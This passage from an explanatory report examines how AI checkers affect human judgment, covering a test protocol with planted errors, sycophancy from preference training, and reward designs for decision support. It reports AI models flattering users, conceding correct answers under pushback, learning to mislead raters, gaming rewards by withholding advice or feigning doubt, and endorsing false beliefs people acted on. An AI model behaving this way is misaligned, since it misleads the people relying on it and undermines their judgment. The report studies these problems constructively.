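| Both | 81% | 89% | 91% |

Without AI, committees gained only two of the eight points that independent errors would have given them. With AI available during the judging, they gained eight of the ten, even though people who use the same AI might be expected to make the same mistakes. Probably the AI corrected many mistakes that the beginners already shared, and they did not simply copy it. When the AI was wrong, the students who used it while judging disagreed with it about two thirds of the time.

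If every student had always deferred to the AI, each student and each committee would have scored 83 percent and made the same five mistakes. The students with the most AI help scored slightly below 83 percent individually, but their committees scored above it. Comparing errors between people can therefore reveal independent judgment that individual accuracy doesn't show.

The workshop-only group shows that learning from AI can have drawbacks. Those students were more accurate than the group without AI, but their errors were no more diverse, and the share of cancers they caught was about five percentage points lower. He and colleagues tested only one AI and one set of 30 scans, so a different mix of AI mistakes could change the result.

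### A minimal test

A hospital or company could use the following procedure to check whether people still judge for themselves. It combines the controls that the studies above lacked.

1. Recruit people who will really use the checker, and choose past cases that they have not seen and that have well-established answers.
2. Ask each person to record an answer, then show the checker's advice on a random two thirds of the cases and nothing on the rest. Ask for a final answer on all of them. The cases without advice show how often people change their minds anyway.
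3. Use the checker's real answers, plus a few planted errors modelled on its past mistakes. Tell participants beforehand that some advice may be deliberately wrong, and afterwards which advice it was.
4. Report H, F, d′ and c with the counts behind them, and the accuracy of the people alone and the checker alone.
5. If people will normally see the advice together with the case, add a group that works this way. Compare its accuracy with that of an unaided group, separately for right and wrong advice.
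6. Some months later, test the users on new cases without the checker, alongside similar people who have not used it. Compare how often members of each group make the same mistakes.

Eye tracking could also show where people look, as in the mammogram study by Taib and colleagues, but a minimal test doesn't need it.

The size of the test depends on how often the AI is wrong. To estimate an F of about 30 percent to within ten points, the hospital needs about 80 conflicts in which the AI is wrong and the person was right. If people are right 75 percent of the time and the AI 85 percent, about 11 percent of cases produce such a conflict. The test then needs about 700 judgments with advice, such as 35 from each of 20 people. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the test needs about 2,100, and avoiding this increase is the main reason to plant errors. In practice, the test should be somewhat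 larger, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

Planted errors make the advice worse than it would be at work, so people's accuracy in the test is not a fair estimate of their normal accuracy. For a two-answer task, the hospital can put the measured H and F into the accuracy formula with the checker's real error rate to estimate whether people with advice would be more accurate than the checker alone. This will probably overestimate people's accuracy, since they know they are being tested and see more errors than usual.

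## Training assistants to support independent judgment

Planted errors and retests show which of a checker's messages helped people judge well, so a developer could also train the checker on the results. Developers have mostly trained language models on whether people like an answer or whether it is correct, and neither measures whether a person judged well after reading it.

### How ratings can reward agreement

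Developers usually train an assistant in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate sample answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher.

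A model trained this way may learn sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants by replying to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. The researchers also analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

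People like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic AI's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Ratings can also favor answers that sound confident and fluent, because people who can't verify an answer have to judge it by how convincing it sounds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that people approved more wrong answers from models trained on an imperfect reward than from models trained on true correctness.

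*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how preference training amplifies a tendency the model already has. In a simple case, where all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βΔ). Here Δ is the extra reward for agreeing, and β is how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. If the model initially agrees with a false claim 20 percent of the time, training raises that to about 40 percent when βΔ is 1, and lowers it to about 8 percent when βΔ is −1 because correcting the user earns more.

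Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to users with false beliefs. On about 30 to 40 percent of prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. On the rest, more training should make the assistant more truthful. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the assistant agrees with a false claim, which requires a reliable way to detect such agreement during training.

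### Doubts about blaming the raters

Recent measurements suggest that raters deserve less of the blame. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The gap was often largest when the user was right. It also varied widely between groups of raters. For false claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in votes from an open website but slightly negative in comparisons by annotators in five countries.

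*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would have after preference training.

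The kind of sycophancy each training stage produces matters for a checker. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguished two kinds in 13 versions of open models. Every model that had only been pretrained already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent from those models but present in every version with further training. When the objection named another answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

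The two studies had different results for pretrained models, which often gave in to objections in Yang and colleagues' tests. Those tests used increasingly forceful rebuttals, including arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues also tested a plain objection. This difference in pressure may explain the different results. Both studies used small models, and leading models may behave differently.

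If Yao and colleagues are right, better ratings alone would not stop a model from drifting towards a doctor's draft, and hiding the draft is still safer. Changes to later training are more likely to stop the model from giving in when the doctor insists. A hospital should also be careful about telling the model who the doctor is, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models.

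### Why rewarding accuracy is not enough

Rewarding correct answers removes the incentive to flatter, but it gives a verdict without evidence the same reward as one with evidence. A developer could instead reward the accuracy of the user's final decision. Whether this helps depends on the people in the training data.

Suppose an assistant is trained with a reward for the accuracy of people's final decisions. If people always follow its advice, the reward equals the assistant's own accuracy, so helping them think doesn't raise it. The reward also provides no useful training signal if people ignore all the advice, because it then depends only on their own accuracy.

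People who accept right and wrong advice at the same rate create a worse incentive. In the earlier example, where the person is right 75 percent of the time and the AI 85 percent, raising the acceptance rate by ten points raises final accuracy, and so the reward, by one point. The model can then get a higher reward by becoming more persuasive, even if its advice gets no better. Rewarding final accuracy favors evidence only if some of the people in training use evidence to tell right advice from wrong.

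### Learning when to give advice

Another approach is to train the AI to decide when to give an opinion. In learning to defer, a model learns to leave a case to the person when the person is more likely than the model to get it right. David Madras and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed it further in 2020. Training requires past cases with correct answers and a record of what people decided.

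Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a related method with 1,096 people. Participants estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. After each estimate, a program either showed them an algorithm's estimate, which they could use to revise their own, or withheld it. The program was trained on 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people, using the actual outcomes to identify when the algorithm had done better than the person. The scores below are one minus the squared error, so higher is better.

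| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 |

The program chose correctly 74 percent of the time. Measured by squared error, people did significantly better with the program than when they always saw the algorithm's estimate, but slightly worse than the algorithm alone. With the program, they were more accurate than the algorithm on another measure that did not square the errors.

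People who saw the algorithm's estimates only in selected cases also kept more of their own judgment. They still predicted zero risk 11 percent of the time. People who always saw the estimates almost stopped predicting zero risk, which the algorithm never did, even though people's zero predictions were more accurate than their other predictions. But when the selective group saw an estimate that differed from their own, they adopted it exactly 74 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people who always saw estimates. People seem to follow advice more when it is rare, which is useful only if the program shows it in the right cases.

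Selective advice also changed the kinds of errors people made, which the average score does not show. When Noti and Chen counted predictions above 30 percent as high risk, people with selective advice wrongly labelled 23 percent of the compliant defendants as high risk, down from 38 percent with constant advice. But they missed 51 percent of those who broke the terms, up from 42 percent. A hospital that trained a checker this way would have to decide how much worse a missed dissection is than an unnecessary scan. Doctors could also learn that when the program gave no advice, it did not expect to improve on their answer.

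*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes a system that gives advice only if the person is at least 50% likely to accept it. This avoids wasting a doctor's time, but it could leave a stubborn doctor without a warning when they are confidently wrong.

### Rewarding the team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argue that developers should train AI for the results of the person and the AI together. In their model, a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. The person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the task alone, which takes effort worth λ. If the person is right with probability a when working alone, a rational person accepts the AI's answer when its stated confidence is at least:

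a − λ/(1 + β)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 1 point, and a person working alone is always right but loses 0.5 points for the effort. The person then does better accepting the AI's answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. Below that threshold, the AI's accuracy makes no difference because the person ignores its answer. The AI can therefore give up some accuracy on hard cases to become more confident and reliable on the others.

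Training for this goal requires labelled cases and estimates of the person's accuracy and costs, but no records of how people behave. Bansal and colleagues tested this training on datasets, assuming a rational user instead of studying real people. For a model that predicted hospital deaths, the expected benefit, calculated from the model's own confidence, rose from 0.694 to 0.760 with almost no loss of accuracy. But the benefit calculated from actual outcomes fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

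On a credit dataset, the model's accuracy fell from 73 to 48 percent, and both measures of benefit ended at 0.5, exactly what the simulated user would get by solving every case alone. The most likely explanation is that the model learned to give low-confidence predictions on every case, so the user never relied on it. The user was worse off than with the old model, which had yielded 0.575 from actual outcomes. Training for teamwork can therefore produce an AI that the user doesn't rely on even when its advice would help.

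### Rewarding later skill

A developer can also include the person's later performance without AI. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward:

reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy on a later question without AI

In this formula, λ is the weight on learning. The researchers collected data from 142 people who chose exercise plans for fictitious clients. The software either gave no help, showed only an explanation, showed a recommendation with an explanation, or offered advice on request. They then chose the best form of help for each situation using reinforcement learning, which finds the actions that lead to the highest reward.

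In the first test, with 316 people, those who enjoy demanding mental work were right 75 percent of the time with the version trained for immediate accuracy, compared with 59 percent on their own and 71 percent for the AI. But the researchers told the software whether the AI was right in each case, which a real checker wouldn't know, so the software could learn to withhold the AI's mistakes.

Training for learning was less successful. In the first test, people who get less enjoyment from such work learned more from the version trained for learning than from the one trained for accuracy, but no more than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In a second test, with 964 people, the version trained for learning had no significant advantage over the one trained for accuracy. The later questions came in the same session, so the tests could not show whether people kept a skill for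 months.

The form of help that reduces over-reliance may also differ from the form that builds skill. People accepted more wrong advice when they saw only an explanation than when they received other forms of help. Yet people who were less enthusiastic about thinking learned more from the version that mainly showed explanations alone.

Developers can also change what users see without changing the model. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners handed less of the work to an assistant if they saw feedback on how much help they had requested. A separate reward for using less help had no detectable effect.

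### Rewarding honest confidence

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning gives the same reward to a lucky guess and a well-supported answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and used this reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90 percent confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 50 percent, the scores are 0.75 and −0.25.

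If an answer has probability p of being right, the model's average reward is highest when it states a confidence of exactly p, and that average is p². The average reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30 percent chance, so the model also does best by giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

A logarithmic penalty for bad confidence, another common way to score forecasts, can instead make a model score better by being wrong on purpose. An honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

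Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. Compared with ordinary training for correctness, their reward reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 points to 3, with about the same accuracy (62.1 and 63.0 percent). It also raised the AUROC from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.69. On other kinds of questions, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68, but the gap was still 21 points. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward.

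The method requires questions whose answers a program can check, and these are easier to find for trivia than for diagnoses. It has also been tested only on models' answers, not on the decisions people make using those answers. Still, people can use a checker's confidence only if it is informative, and this reward trains for that directly.

### An illustrative reward

*Brainrot* (2026) proposes rewarding assistants for promoting critical thinking, alongside other goals. A reward based on people's decisions would avoid having to grade how thought-provoking an answer sounds. The formula below is only an illustration, and none of these studies tested it:

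reward = final accuracy − a × (right judgments overturned by wrong advice) − b × (fall in unaided accuracy later)

The second term is a share of all cases, and a and b set the size of the penalties. To calculate the reward, a developer needs people's first answers, the correct answers and a later test without AI.

Suppose both penalties have a weight of 1, and the person is right 75 percent of the time and the AI 85 percent, as before. One simulated user adopts whatever answer the checker gives or implies. Another looks at the evidence, and accepts 80 percent of right advice and 20 percent of wrong advice when the checker points to some. If the checker gives only a flat verdict, this user has nothing to check and accepts half of all conflicting advice. The table's figures for later loss of skill are invented.

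| User and message | Final accuracy | Right judgments overturned | Later loss | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows, flat verdict | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Always follows, pointer to evidence | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Checks evidence, flat verdict | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Checks evidence, pointer to evidence | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The penalties do not help with users who always follow the assistant, because both messages still earn the same reward and training does not push the model toward the pointer. When the user checks evidence, the pointer already scores ten points higher on final accuracy alone, and the penalties only widen the gap.

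The penalties matter more when a persuasive verdict would slightly improve accuracy. Suppose a verdict is so convincing that people always adopt it, while a pointer leads them to weigh advice as well as the 46 physicians described earlier did. Final accuracy is 0.850 with the verdict and 0.847 with the pointer, so a reward for accuracy alone would favor the verdict. But the verdict overturns correct judgments in 11 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the pointer, so even a small penalty for overturning them would favor the pointer.

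This protection sacrifices more accuracy as the AI improves. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time and people weigh its advice just as well as before, final accuracy is 0.95 with the verdict and 0.89 with the pointer. Per 1,000 cases, the pointer would prevent wrong advice from overturning 24 right judgments but cause about 61 more errors overall. For the pointer to score higher, the penalty would have to count each overturned judgment about two and a half times, on top of the error already included in final accuracy. A hospital would need a strong reason to accept the extra errors, such as evidence that losing the doctors' skill would eventually do more harm.

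### How the reward could backfire

A checker that never gives advice can't overturn a right judgment. With the user who always follows advice, silence would earn a reward of 0.75, more than either message in the table, even though advice would prevent 100 errors in every 1,000 cases. The model would learn to withhold useful information, much as Bansal's credit model seems to have become useless. In this example, if the two penalties had equal weights, advice would earn more than silence only when those weights were below about 0.6. A developer could also require the checker to report every disagreement that involves serious harm, whatever the reward.

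The model could learn to select evidence that moves a particular doctor towards its own answer. This might raise accuracy, but the doctor would not be judging independently. Noti and Chen used one program to estimate risk and another to decide when to show the estimate, partly so that the first would not be trained to distort its estimates to influence people. A checker could use the same division, with one part trained only to give accurate answers and well-calibrated confidence, and another to choose how to present them. The second part could still mislead by leaving things out, so doctors should be able to see all of the evidence.

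Asking users afterwards may not reveal the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations in which people acted on false beliefs that an AI had endorsed, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of these people continued to hold the false beliefs after acting on them.

A model rewarded for people's final accuracy might also learn to sound unsure when it isn't. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges placed at random raised people's accuracy by about nine points. Damani's reward discourages feigned doubt because misstating confidence lowers the reward by the square of the error. Claiming 60 percent instead of an honest 95 lowers it by about 0.12, more than the 0.09 gained from the nine-point improvement. Claiming 75 percent lowers it by only 0.04, so a developer would have to give honesty a larger weight to prevent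 smaller distortions.

Developers would probably do much of this training with simulated users, since people are slow and expensive. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that small assistants improved after training with simulated users, but it measured how many checklist items their answers satisfied, not whether anyone's judgment improved. Buçinca and colleagues chose data from real people because wrong assumptions about users would produce bad policies. One assumption they cited is that explanations help people decide when to rely on an AI, which experiments have mostly failed to confirm.

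One safeguard is to test an assistant with simulated users that were not used in its training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a design that does this and also uses tasks from real people. But if every simulated user checks evidence more carefully than a tired doctor does, the test results would still be better than the results in a hospital. Developers therefore still need a final test with real users.

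Finally, some people want only an answer. A nurse who needs to convert a dose from pounds to kilograms gains little from a guiding question and loses time answering it. It would be better to apply the penalties only to decisions where a wrong answer could do serious harm, or where the person is trying to learn. Users could then ask for a direct answer to anything else.

### Developers' standards and a benchmark

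AI developers have begun to publish standards for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behavior. In a summary of an earlier version, OpenAI listed "Seek the truth together" among its principles and compared the model to a high-integrity human assistant. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that this earlier version was also meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to protect users' epistemic autonomy, or ability to reach conclusions through their own reasoning.

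These standards set goals for a model's answers, but a developer still has to measure whether users think for themselves. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviors they considered supportive of human agency, the capacity to shape one's own future. One language model wrote 500 test messages for each behavior, and another graded the replies by deducting points for faults.

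| Behavior | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respects the user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Corrects misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourages learning | 33.5% |
| Maintains social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asks clarifying questions | 24.2% |

Newer models have since replaced those tested, but some of the differences are still informative. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values. Newer versions did not always support agency better. On maintaining social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 percent, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13 percent.

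The benchmark grades what a model writes, not what people do after reading it, so a response can score well and still have bad effects. The benchmark gives credit for clarifying questions, but in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, such questions made people review recommendations less carefully and accept more faulty ones. It also gives credit for leaving a decision to the user, even though the user may choose worse than the model would.

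People also disagree about what supports agency. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to grade some of the same replies, and individuals' grades agreed only weakly with the rest of the group's (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The AI grader agreed more closely with the average human score, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to use the benchmark's scores as training targets. A model trained on them could learn to ask questions and decline to make decisions even when this doesn't help people judge better.
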